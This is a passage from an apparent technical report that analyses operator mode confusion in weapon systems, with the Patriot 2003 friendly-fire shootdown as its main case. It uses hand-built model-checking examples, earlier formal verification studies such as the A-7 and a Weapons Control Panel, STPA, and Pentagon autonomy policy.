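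The Eurofighter case is even weaker evidence of mode confusion. On 7 August 2018, Spanish and French fighters on NATO's Baltic air policing mission were practising over southern Estonia when a Spanish Eurofighter fired a live air-to-air missile. Nobody was hurt, and searchers did not find the missile. Officials attributed the launch to a breach of safety rules, which does not establish that the pilot meant to simulate a shot and believed his weapons were safe, as Balzano believed of his gun. A pilot might skip a check and so lose track of a setting, which would be mode confusion, or know the setting and press the wrong control, which would not.

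### A failed sensor on USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and the sailors who had recently come on watch reportedly did not know this.

The broken identification system had an effect on the watch similar to that of mode confusion, though it was not mode confusion because nobody had set the system to "failed". A missing friendly reply is grounds for suspicion only when the system is working. The display could look the same whether the system was working or broken, and the watch needed to know which it was.

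A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, already warned Aegis crews that the identification equipment may be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to look at a silent contact. If time is short, however, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice under pressure could shoot down a friendly aircraft even if they suspected a fault. If they knew the equipment had failed, they would at least know not to count the silence as evidence that the contact was hostile.

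A comparison with the operator's model could still cover such a case, by treating the failure as an event that the watch cannot observe.

### Handovers and secret records

In the autopilot cases, the automation often changed mode by itself and the pilots missed the change. Among these weapons, only the GPS receiver changed its own state, if the official's explanation is correct. According to Hawley, the Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode throughout, and the person who did not allow for it was at a different console. Prosecutors said that in the Taiwanese launch, one sailor set the mode and another acted in it. On Gettysburg, one watch took over from another.

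As with Korean Air Lines flight 007, a search for uncommanded mode changes would have flagged nothing in the Patriot order. A check against the director's beliefs could have found the problem, provided that the model treated the director and the battery crews as separate people. Combining them into one operator with all their knowledge would hide it.

Outsiders cannot do this for the real systems because so little of the record is public. The Pentagon keeps the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot classified, and the published summary covers all three friendly-fire incidents in about a page. The Army's own board reports are also classified, though Hawley quotes phrases from them, including the judgement that Patriot is "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Even Hawley does not mention whether the director's console displayed the batteries' engagement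 mode, so we cannot tell whether the director overlooked or forgot something he could have seen, or had to keep the most important setting of the weapons under his control in his head.

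## A worked check of an automatic engagement mode

Outsiders cannot check Patriot's real software, but the order of 2 April 2003 is simple enough to model by hand. The illustrative state machine below is based on public accounts of that order and leaves out most of what a missile battery does.

The accounts disagree on whether the tactical director meant to fire. In Hawley's account, which the model follows, the director wanted the launchers ready and did not mean to fire. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with Echo Battery until shortly before the shootdown, tells much the same story from unnamed sources in *Blue On Blue*. Riggs writes that an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers "up to operate", which set off an automated launch of two missiles. According to Central Command's summary, as Ricks reported it, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.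 If so, there was no mode confusion, though the summary may have described the order only by its effect. Recordings cannot settle the matter, because Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

### Eight states and one mismatch

The machine has three settings with two positions each: engagement mode (semi-automatic or automatic), launcher (standby or ready) and hostile track (absent or present). That gives eight states. The rule for firing is:

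fires = ready ∧ track ∧ (automatic ∨ ordered)

"Ordered" means a person has given the order to fire. It is an input, like the F-16's trigger squeeze, so the search tries every state with and without the order.

The operator is the director, and his model is the same machine without the engagement mode:

expects = ready ∧ track ∧ ordered

The property is that the machine never launches when the director's model does not predict it:

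fires → expects

| Launcher | Track | Machine in semi-automatic | Machine in automatic | Director's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Absent | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| Standby | Present | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | Absent | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | Present | Launch if ordered | Launch | Launch if ordered |

The director's model agrees with the machine in seven of the eight states. In the eighth, where the mode is automatic, the launcher is ready and a track is present, the machine can launch without an order. This is what Degani and Heymann call a blocking state.

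The search starts with the mode automatic, the launcher in standby and no track, which was the arrangement after the Tornado shootdown. For now, nobody touches the mode switch. The search can then reach four states, and it finds two counterexamples of three events each:

| Step | Track first | Ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Automatic, standby, no track | Automatic, standby, no track |
| 1 | Track appears: automatic, standby, track | Director orders ready: automatic, ready, no track |
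| 2 | Director orders ready: automatic, ready, track | Track appears: automatic, ready, track |
| 3 | Launch, with no order to fire | Launch, with no order to fire |

No other sequence is as short, because a launch needs both a track and a ready launcher. Hawley describes the track-first sequence in his account of the shootdown. The ready-first sequence can occur without an emergency. A director might bring the launchers to ready as a precaution during a quiet hour, and the next track the radar reported would trigger a launch. Hours could pass between his order and the launch, so he would be unlikely to connect the two.

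### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to show the engagement mode on the director's display. Suppose the director reads it before every order, as Rushby assumed the pilot reads the capture light, and his mental model now includes the mode. When he reads "automatic" and still orders the launchers to ready, he expects a launch, so the property holds for both sequences. The machine still fires as it did before, so the repair helps only because a director who knew what the order would do might not give it. If he fails to read the display even once, the original counterexample of track, ready, launch returns. The eye-tracking studies of airline pilots suggest that such lapses are likely.

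Another repair is to add a confirmation step. When the director orders ready in automatic mode, the console displays a warning that this will release missiles at any qualifying track, and the launchers stay in standby until he confirms. His confirmation counts as an order to fire and stands until the launchers return to standby. The property holds again, and the director does not have to remember to look for anything. However, he may confirm out of habit. The Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and a crew trained that way could easily learn to press "confirm" as one more step in the drill.

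The last repair switches the machine to semi-automatic whenever the launchers go to ready, so nothing launches until somebody gives the order to fire. On Hawley's account, this is what the director thought he was doing. The repair makes "if the launcher is ready, the mode is semi-automatic" an invariant, because the launcher starts in standby, the ready order sets both the launcher state and the mode, and no other event changes the mode. The proof depends on the launcher starting in standby. If a battery begins in automatic with its launchers already ready, as batteries presumably did before the Tornado shootdown, nobody gives a ready order, the mode is never reset, and the next track produces a launch.

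The reset is also an indirect mode change, and it can cause a surprise that the property does not cover. Suppose the director knows the batteries are in automatic and orders them to ready because he wants a launch. After the track and ready events, he waits for a missile that will not launch until he gives another order. To catch this, an engineer must also check the converse, that the machine launches whenever the director's mental model predicts a launch. The reset fails that check unless the console also shows him that the launchers are now ready in semi-automatic.

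### A change of watch

We now add an event in which a new director takes over. He can see the launchers and the track on his screen, but he assumes that the mode is semi-automatic and doesn't know his predecessor's orders. This resembles Rushby's model of a forgetful pilot, except that every new director starts with the same assumption.

The display repair fails in a sequence of four events: ready, change of watch, track, launch. The first director read "automatic" and brought the launchers to ready knowing what would follow. His successor has not yet given an order, so nothing has prompted him to read the display.

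The confirmation repair fails in five steps: ready, confirmation, change of watch, track, launch. The operator who gave the confirmation has gone off duty before the launch.

The reset passes the check. The new director assumes that the mode is semi-automatic, and he is right whenever the launchers are ready. He may be wrong while they are in standby, but nothing can fire then. Of the three repairs, only the reset makes the machine behave as an uninformed person would expect.

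The search also returns sequences in which the watch changes after the track has appeared and the launchers are ready, just before the missile launches. The model allows these because it has no clock. In practice, an automatic launch follows within seconds, which leaves little time for a watch change, so an engineer could reasonably ignore these sequences.

Two patches could address these failures. The first is for the new director to read the mode aloud before he takes over. That relies on people following a procedure, and the watch on USS Gettysburg reportedly took over without learning that the ship's identification system had failed. The second is for the machine to put the launchers in standby at every change of watch, so that the new director must himself order them to ready and gets the question. The battery cannot fire during the short gap this leaves, but the battalion could cover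 it by staggering watch changes across its batteries.

### Two people at two sites

The check so far has assumed one operator. The real director and battery crews were at different sites, so each now has a separate model, as Rushby suggested for such cases. The director's model still lacks the engagement mode, but the crews' model includes it.

| Event | Director expects | Battery crew expect |
|---|---|---|
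| Track appears | No launch yet | No launch yet |
| Director orders ready, crew comply | No launch until he orders it | Launch |
| Launch | Surprise | As predicted |

Each of them acts sensibly on what they believe. To the crew, "ready" in automatic mode is an order to engage, so they have no reason to question it. Since the launch surprises only one of them, the property has to be defined for a particular person, and the obvious choice is whoever holds engagement authority. The public accounts do not establish what Echo's crew believed about the mode, so their half of the table is a guess.

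A second site also means that somebody else can change the mode. Suppose that the crew can now switch between automatic and semi-automatic at any time without telling the director. All three repairs then fail:

| Repair | One director, mode left alone | After a change of watch | Crew can switch the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode on the director's display | Holds if he reads it | Fails: ready, change of watch, track, launch | Fails: semi-automatic, ready, automatic, track, launch |
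| Confirmation of a ready order in automatic | Holds | Fails: ready, confirmation, change of watch, track, launch | Fails: semi-automatic, ready, automatic, track, launch |
| Reset to semi-automatic | Holds | Holds | Fails: track, ready, automatic, launch |

The display and the confirmation both fail when the mode changes after the director's ready order. He gives the order while the mode is semi-automatic, so the display is correct and the machine does not request confirmation. Then the crew switch to automatic. The display changes, but the director has no order to give and does not look at it. Checking beliefs only after the operator's own actions, as Rushby did for the MD-88, is not safe for a weapon in automatic mode, which can fire while the director is doing nothing.

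The confirmation can fail even if nobody touches the mode switch. If the confirmation prompt appears at the battery, where the crew operate the launchers, the sequence is track, ready, crew confirm, launch. The crew know the mode is automatic and think the director wants to fire, so they confirm.

The reset fails because the crew turn automatic mode back on. They might well do so, since Army guidance had made automatic the default and a mode that keeps switching itself off would seem like a nuisance. A lock-out could prevent this by refusing to select automatic while the launchers are ready. The invariant then holds again, but automatic mode and ready launchers can never coincide, so the system never fires by itself and the automatic mode on the panel does nothing. Commanders did something similar after the shootdown when, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, they barred Patriot crews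 from putting launchers on fully automatic modes. Because this was an order, it worked only as long as the crews remembered and obeyed it.

A less drastic rule keeps the automatic mode and passes all three tests. The dangerous combination is automatic and ready, because from there a track is enough. There are only two ways into it, and the rule guards both:

1. If the mode is automatic, an order to bring the launchers to ready takes effect only when the director confirms it as an order to engage.
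2. If the launchers are ready, a switch to automatic takes effect only when the director confirms it in the same way.
3. A change of watch puts the launchers in standby.

The invariant is "if the mode is automatic and the launchers are ready, the director now on duty has ordered engagement". The first two parts of the rule preserve it at every step that can make both conditions true, and the third preserves it when the director changes. Tracks appearing or disappearing do not affect it, nor does a return to standby or semi-automatic. So the current director has authorised every launch.

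This rule can still fail if the director forgets the mode after the confirmation, as in the sequence ready, confirmation, forgetting, track, launch. That sequence is plausible, because the real director may have forgotten the mode. The lock-out prevents this failure but removes the automatic mode.

The rule also needs a working link between the two sites. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and that even this was sometimes weak. If the link is down, the director cannot confirm, and the battery cannot fire automatically at a real missile. The property still holds, but its converse does not. One solution is to ask the battery commander to confirm whenever the battery is operating autonomously, since he is then responsible anyway.

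### Ninety seconds

Each repair takes time, and a battery under missile attack has little of it. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The tightest published limit is for Iraq's short-range FROG-7, which a battery must detect and engage within roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

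| Missile | Time available | Left after detection and loading | Left after verification too |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROG-7 | About 90 seconds to detect and engage | 50 seconds | 40 seconds, or 10 too few |
| Al Samoud | 3 to 4 minutes of flight | 140 to 200 seconds | 80 to 190 seconds |
| Al Hussein | 6 to 7 minutes of flight | 320 to 380 seconds | 260 to 370 seconds |

The figures for Al Samoud and Al Hussein are whole flight times, so the interceptor's own flight has to fit within the time that remains. The student's timings are rough and unsourced. Al Hussein, a lengthened Scud, did not matter in 2003 because Iraq fired no Scuds. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* lists Al Samoud and Ababil-100 missiles among those that Iraq did fire.

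Nobody has published how long the repairs would take, so these times are guesses. A glance at a display takes a second or two. A question and answer might take 5 seconds at the director's own console and 10 over a voice link. Either repair would fit within the FROG-7's 90 seconds unless verification is slow, and the slowest verification exceeds that limit even without a repair.

The delay from the reset depends on when the director checks the track. If he checks it while the launchers come to ready, as he apparently wanted to, the reset adds only the time for one more order. If he starts checking afterwards, it could add the full 60 seconds. The rule that guards both ways into automatic and ready adds no delay when a track appears, provided that the director confirmed beforehand. However, confirming earlier gives him more time to forget that he did.

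On 2 April, the director may have had less time than any of these figures. Riggs's sources said the screens showed a missile about to hit Echo Battery's position and the officer gave his order with only seconds left. A director who believed the screens would probably have answered "yes" to a confirmation question. He might also have ordered the launch himself after a reset, although a few seconds could have been enough for a useful check. The crew could press a tab that showed whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but according to Riggs, the missiles launched before anyone could read it.

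There is some evidence that extra time helps. Within minutes, the display at Alpha Battery, about 100 miles behind Echo, changed its classification of White's fellow pilot from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. Riggs reports that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to look at the flight data, because they were farther back and had more time. They did not fire. Alpha's launch must have required a human action, since a battery in automatic mode with ready launchers would have fired without one.

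The case against delay in Bertuccelli's slides is that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, and a mistaken launch fewer than ten. If so, a repair that lets even one missile through would have to prevent hundreds of mistaken launches to be worthwhile. But the figure of thousands depends on a chemical warhead or something like it, which Iraq turned out not to have, and a 5-second delay will rarely change whether an interception succeeds. The numbers are therefore a stronger reason to reject the full lock-out than to reject a question on a console.

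### The false track

None of these checks could have caught the false track. In the model, "track appears" is an event that can happen at any time, and neither the machine nor the director checks whether the track is real. The property requires that a person ordered the launch. Under the reset, the sequence false track, ready, order to fire, launch satisfies this property even though the pilot dies.

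*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the system's wrong identification. According to Bertuccelli's 2004 slides, both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode, but Scharre had more of the record available. If he is right, the Tornado's crew died even though the battery required human approval, the same safeguard that the reset would have restored for White.

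An engineer could add a fourth setting that records whether the track is real, making sixteen states, and check that the machine never launches at a false track. Every repair then fails this check, because nothing in the model lets the director tell a false track from a real one. If the engineer gave him a speed check that always exposes a false track, the property would hold, but only because the model assumes the speed check works. Radar tests would have to establish whether it works in practice.

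The model also doesn't cover how often false tracks appear, so it can show only that a launch is possible. In 2003 there were 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, or about 2.5 million pairs of battery and flight. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with possible observations in the millions, even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. At one failure per million pairs, there would be two or three failures.

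The two-site model could include each site's belief about the track, which would expose one more weakness. According to the summary that Ricks reported, two batteries and the command post each mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. If their errors were independent and each site were wrong one time in a hundred, all three would be wrong together one time in a million, so their agreement would be strong evidence. But if interference between the radars caused the error, or the sites were passing each other the same data, agreement among three sites could be hardly better evidence than one site's report. A model checker can show that all three beliefs trace back to one radar report if the model includes the links between the sites.

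Crews did learn to doubt the tracks. The day after the shootdown, Riggs's sources said, Echo's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its battalion. The battery had the authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system enough to do so. They had little training to go on because the on-site trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

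## Formal checks of military control software and what weapons policy asks

The Patriot model in the previous section is based on public accounts of the system. Researchers with access to real specifications have published formal checks of a few military systems, including an attack aircraft, a weapons control panel and an unmanned aircraft. None of these checks modelled what an operator believes.

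### The A-7's mode tables

*Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) describes techniques a US Navy team developed to specify exactly what the A-7 attack aircraft's flight software, which was already in service, should do. The method, later called Software Cost Reduction (SCR), puts requirements into tables. Some tables list the modes and the events that move the system between them, and others give the value of each output in each mode. For example, in certain modes a tone starts when the pilot presses the weapon release button and stops when he lets go.

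A program can check such a table for two kinds of mistake. Suppose a row gives an output a different value under each of the conditions *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃. The row is sound if:

*c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ *c*₃ is always true, and no two of the conditions are ever true together

If no condition is true in some situation, the table has a missing case. If two are true at once, the table gives two answers, the fault Byrnes and Sturton found in the cruise control standard.

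Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) report in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* that their checker took a few minutes to find 17 missing cases and 57 cases with two answers in a revised version of the A-7 document. Two independent review teams had overlooked all of them, although the table format was meant to make such errors obvious. Other researchers later found more errors in the document by model checking.

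The method also works on a larger scale. Lockheed engineers used a version of it in 1993 and 1994 for the C-130J military transport. The aircraft's flight program had about 230,000 lines of code, and the specification filled more than 1,000 tables. But tables like these include the pilot only as a source of inputs, such as a press of the release button, and leave out which mode he thought he was in.

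### The Weapons Control Panel

Heitmeyer and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory also checked the draft specification for a Weapons Control Panel in an unnamed US military system. Operators use the panel to monitor weapons and prepare to launch them. Its switches open and close valves and doors, and its lights show the state of the equipment and orders from a separate launch control system. Officials expected the software to be about 15,000 lines long. The contractor's draft had 258 variables and described, in prose, six safety properties that the software had to satisfy.

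The panel has four modes: initialization, monitor, operate and test. The draft hardly used them, and most of its formulas did not refer to the mode at all. One light does serve as a mode annunciator:

| Lamp-check switch | Panel in test mode? | Test-mode light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | No | Off |
| Down | Yes | Flashing |
| Up | Yes or no | On |

While the lamp-check switch is up, the light looks the same whether or not the panel is in test mode. This is a sensible way to test a bulb and probably harmless if the operator soon puts the switch back, but the 2016 Taiwanese launch shows why an engineer would want to know about any state in which the light looks the same in test mode and live operation. Heitmeyer and colleagues were not looking for this kind of problem.

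The property they checked concerned a vent valve. The panel should open the valve only if at least one of two pressure sensors, A and B, has a reading in the safe range, in pounds per square inch:

valve opens → (7.7 < A < 15.3) ∨ (7.7 < B < 15.3)

The pressures could take any value, so the full specification had infinitely many states. The team shrank it in four steps:

1. They scanned the contractor's formulas and converted them into SCR tables. Merging duplicates and cleaning up the definitions left 233 variables.
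2. They kept only the variables that could affect the property. A program started from the three variables in the formula and traced everything they depended on, which left 55.
3. They replaced exact pressures with ranges. The specification and the property compare sensor B's reading with only six numbers (1.8, 7.7, 9.2, 14.8, 15.3 and 21.0), so seven ranges are enough.
4. One variable depended on the difference between the two sensors, which ranges cannot express. They let it be true or false at any time.

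Like the impossible flights in Rushby's MD-88 model, the last step can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real violation.

Spin found a violation in less than 30 seconds. In the five input events of the counterexample, both pressure readings rise from 12 to 18, and the valve's own sensor reports that the valve is open when it is closed. The panel then opens the valve, although neither reading is in the safe range. The team replayed the sequence in a simulator of the full specification and confirmed that it was not a false alarm. Safety engineers who knew the panel agreed that it was a true safety violation. It could have damaged the weapon system. Some of the other violations were improbable because they needed all three sensors to fail, but for this one the valve sensor's failure was enough if the pressure was already dangerous.

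The exercise, including the translation, took slightly more than one person-week, which is little work for finding a fault in a weapon's launch equipment. The contractor had written the draft without knowing the method.

This model represents the operators as switches that can change position at any time, within physical limits. For example, a dial has to pass through "monitor" on its way from "off" to "operate". This works well for finding faults that no operator could prevent, like the vent valve's, but it doesn't help with a mistake like the Patriot director's, which depended on what he believed.

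### Model checking against testing on an unmanned aircraft

Heitmeyer's team had to start from a paper document. Engineers now often draw control software as block diagrams in tools such as Simulink, which can run the diagrams and generate code from them. In a NASA programme, Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota wrote translators that turn these diagrams into input for several model checkers and theorem provers. The analyst can then check the design itself rather than a guess at it, which is what Rushby's MD-88 model was.

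*Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes a comparison of model checking with testing. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the comparison, which used flight control software that Lockheed Martin had written for an unmanned aircraft. Two teams worked separately from the same requirements on the logic that manages the aircraft's redundant components. The model checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the testing team found none.

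The comparison was not entirely even, because the testers spent about half as much time as the other team and did not run a full test programme. Lockheed Martin rated none of the errors as serious enough to affect flight safety, and three of the 12 concerned requirements that the software did not yet implement. Still, many of the errors appeared only when several failures occurred close together or in an unusual order. A model checker tries all of these sequences, which testers seldom do.

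The study did not model a ground operator, and the logic it covered has little to do with one. The Predator B's engine stopped over Arizona in 2006 because of a lever on a console. Even a complete check of the aircraft's failure handling would not have included that lever.

### Tracing routes to an inadvertent launch

In all of these studies, somebody first had to write the property. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed, is meant to find out what the properties should be. The analysts work by hand:

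1. They list the losses to prevent, such as a missile launch that nobody wanted, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. It includes commanders, operators, software and equipment, with commands going one way and feedback the other.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
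4. For each dangerous case, they work out why the controller might do it. A wrong belief about the system's state is one of the standard reasons.

In the mid-2000s, analysts used STPA to look for ways the US ballistic missile defence system could launch inadvertently. According to Leveson, they found so many that fixing them delayed deployment and testing by six months. In many of these cases, every component worked as its designers intended, and the danger came from how the components interacted. Leveson has an interest in the method's success, and the details of the system are not public, so this is weaker evidence than a published counterexample that others can replay.

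The Patriot order of 2003, "bring your launchers to ready", shows what the method adds. An analyst who reached this command in step 3 would have to ask when it is dangerous. One answer is "when the batteries are in automatic mode and the director doesn't want to fire". In step 4, the analyst would then consider the director's training, the voice link and the commanders' decision to use standby as a safeguard. A state machine of the battery includes these only if the modeller thinks to add them.

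But the vent valve violation depended on a particular sequence of five events among 55 variables, and an analyst working through a diagram could easily miss it. STPA also doesn't search exhaustively, so when the analysts stop, they can't tell whether they have found every route or run out of ideas. It doesn't automatically test repairs either. Rushby's first two repairs to the MD-88 each brought a new surprise, which he discovered within a second by rerunning the search.

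Engineers can use STPA and model checking together, since STPA produces statements of the form "this command must not take effect in that state", which a model checker can test. Bishop and colleagues' adaptation of STPA to mode confusion would extend the analysis to the operator.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on weapons that can fire by themselves is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first edition, issued in November 2012, was meant to reduce the chance of failures leading to "unintended engagements". According to the Federation of American Scientists, it listed human-machine interaction failures and software coding errors as separate causes. Mode confusion fits neither category neatly, since it can occur even when the software has no coding error and the operator follows his training.

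The current edition of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons took effect on 25 January 2023, according to *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023). Breaking Defense found that it had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for officials, but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. It may soon be replaced, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by the start of December 2026.

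The directive's central rule is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. It also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing, but it does not tell developers to use model checking or proof. MIL-STD-1472, the department's human-engineering standard, covers displays and controls in much more detail. On modes, its basic demand is that the operator can see which one is active. An engineer could write that demand as a property of every pair of reachable states *s* and *t*:

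display(*s*) = display(*t*) → mode(*s*) = mode(*t*)

The test-mode light fails this check while the lamp-check switch is up, unless something else on the panel shows the mode. Several of the directive's requirements can also become properties:

| Requirement | Property a program could check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The interface gives feedback on the system's status | States in which the weapon responds differently to the same command never look alike | Whether the operator looks |
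| Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The switch-off procedure, started in any reachable state, ends in a state where the weapon cannot fire | Whether they can carry it out in time |
| The weapon keeps to the time and area the commander intended, or stops or asks for further input | It never fires outside those limits without new input from the operator | Whether its clock and position are right |
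| If an unmanned vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon loses its link, the weapon does not choose new targets | After the link fails, it fires only at targets that an operator had already selected | Whether it is still following the same target |
| After a software change, testers identify new operating states and transitions | The old and new state machines have the same reachable states and transitions, apart from a list of intended changes | Changes that do not affect the modes |
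| Trained operators can readily understand the interface | None | Everything; this needs trials with operators |
| People exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | None | Everything; "appropriate" is a decision for commanders and lawyers |

The requirement about software changes is the closest to formal methods because it treats the weapon as a state machine. Running scenarios reveals only the new states that those scenarios reach, whereas a model checker can list every new state if the model matches the software.

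Modes also determine how much scrutiny a weapon gets. The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are designed to select and engage targets by themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. An engineer can use a model checker to search for any reachable state in which the weapon fires without an order. The search finds nothing if the software has no such mode, but if only a rule keeps operators out of the mode, the search will find it once the modelled operator selects that mode.

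NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong as a description of the equipment, as Patriot's automatic mode shows. It could be true only if a person who chose the mode hours earlier still counts as in the loop. That gives little protection, as the change of watch in the previous section shows.

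### Mode logic around a learned component

Many newer weapons and targeting tools contain a component trained on examples, such as a program that classifies objects in camera images. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

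An engineer cannot usefully write a large image classifier as a state machine, because nobody specified a rule by which it distinguishes a tank from a truck. But he can leave it out of the model in the way that Heitmeyer's team left out the difference between the pressure sensors, by letting its output be anything at any time. Suppose that a drone may fire only inside an approved area, and only if the operator orders the shot or has confirmed automatic engagement. Its firing rule is:

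fires = target ∧ inside ∧ (ordered ∨ (automatic ∧ confirmed))

"Target" is the classifier's output. The property to check is:

fires → inside ∧ (ordered ∨ confirmed)

This holds even if the classifier labels every object a target, because the firing rule also requires the other conditions. In real software, the main work is to show that no other path leads to a launch and that a confirmation expires when it should, for instance at a change of watch. The check does not establish that the object is a real target, and in the Patriot case the track was false. To judge whether a target is real, the department still depends on testing the classifier and monitoring it in service.

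The check becomes more informative if the designers let the drone switch itself to automatic when the classifier detects an incoming attack. If we then check the property "only the operator changes the mode", the search returns a one-event counterexample in which the classifier reports an attack and the mode becomes automatic. A single misclassification could therefore take engagement authority away from a person. The firing rule still requires a confirmation, which limits the damage, but if an operator confirmed earlier and then returned to semi-automatic, the old confirmation could count again.

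Designers may also want the opposite, a drone that falls back to human approval when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier's output is unconstrained, the search will find sequences in which the mode switches at every step, and the operator can't know whether the next shot needs his approval. One repair is to let the drone fall back by itself but let only the operator restore automatic mode. This takes some of his attention, but the mode can then surprise him only by switching to human approval.

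This kind of surprise will matter more if AI systems initiate more actions. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them in current practice. In this report's terms, that is a move from semi-automatic toward automatic operation. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. If both statements describe the same future system, its operators will sometimes approve actions and sometimes only watch for bad ones, and they will need to know which they are doing at any given moment.

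Recent Pentagon rules on software and testing give engineers some reasons to check mode logic formally, though none requires it. Guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires people to review any change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Human review is useful but can miss errors, as two teams of reviewers did with 74 errors in the A-7 tables. A model checker can test mode logic the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

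ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, also from September, stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Comparing the state machines before and after an update would quickly find some material changes but would not reliably rule out others, because retraining a classifier can change what the weapon shoots at without changing any mode or transition.

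### Many vehicles under one operator

One operator may also have to keep track of many machines. If he controls 20 drones and each has four modes, there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of modes. If the drones are identical, a model checker can often reduce this to 1,771 cases by counting how many are in each mode. Those counts are enough for some of the operator's decisions, but before sending a drone over friendly troops he needs to know that drone's mode. If he needs two seconds to read each drone's annunciator, checking all 20 takes 40 seconds, and some modes may have changed by then.

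Group commands are a bigger danger than the number of drones. Suppose he orders all 20 drones to "ready" when 17 are in semi-automatic mode and three are in automatic. The order prepares 17 weapons and may release three, which is the same problem as the Patriot director's order, but within a single command. An engineer could require that a group command never release weapons on some vehicles while only preparing them on others. To meet this requirement, the console could leave the vehicles in automatic mode out of the command and list them for a separate decision.

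Mode confusion is harder to find in a mixed fleet. Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, would let regional commanders choose their own combinations of them. Competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises can show whether a system works and whether people can use it, but they are less likely to produce the rare combination in which the same command means different things on two manufacturers' drones. Rushby's proposal for pilots moving from an A320 to an A340 would fit here. Analysts would write down how an operator trained on one drone believes it behaves, compare that with the mode logic of the other, and use the counterexamples to change the design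 or the training before the operator controls both from one console.
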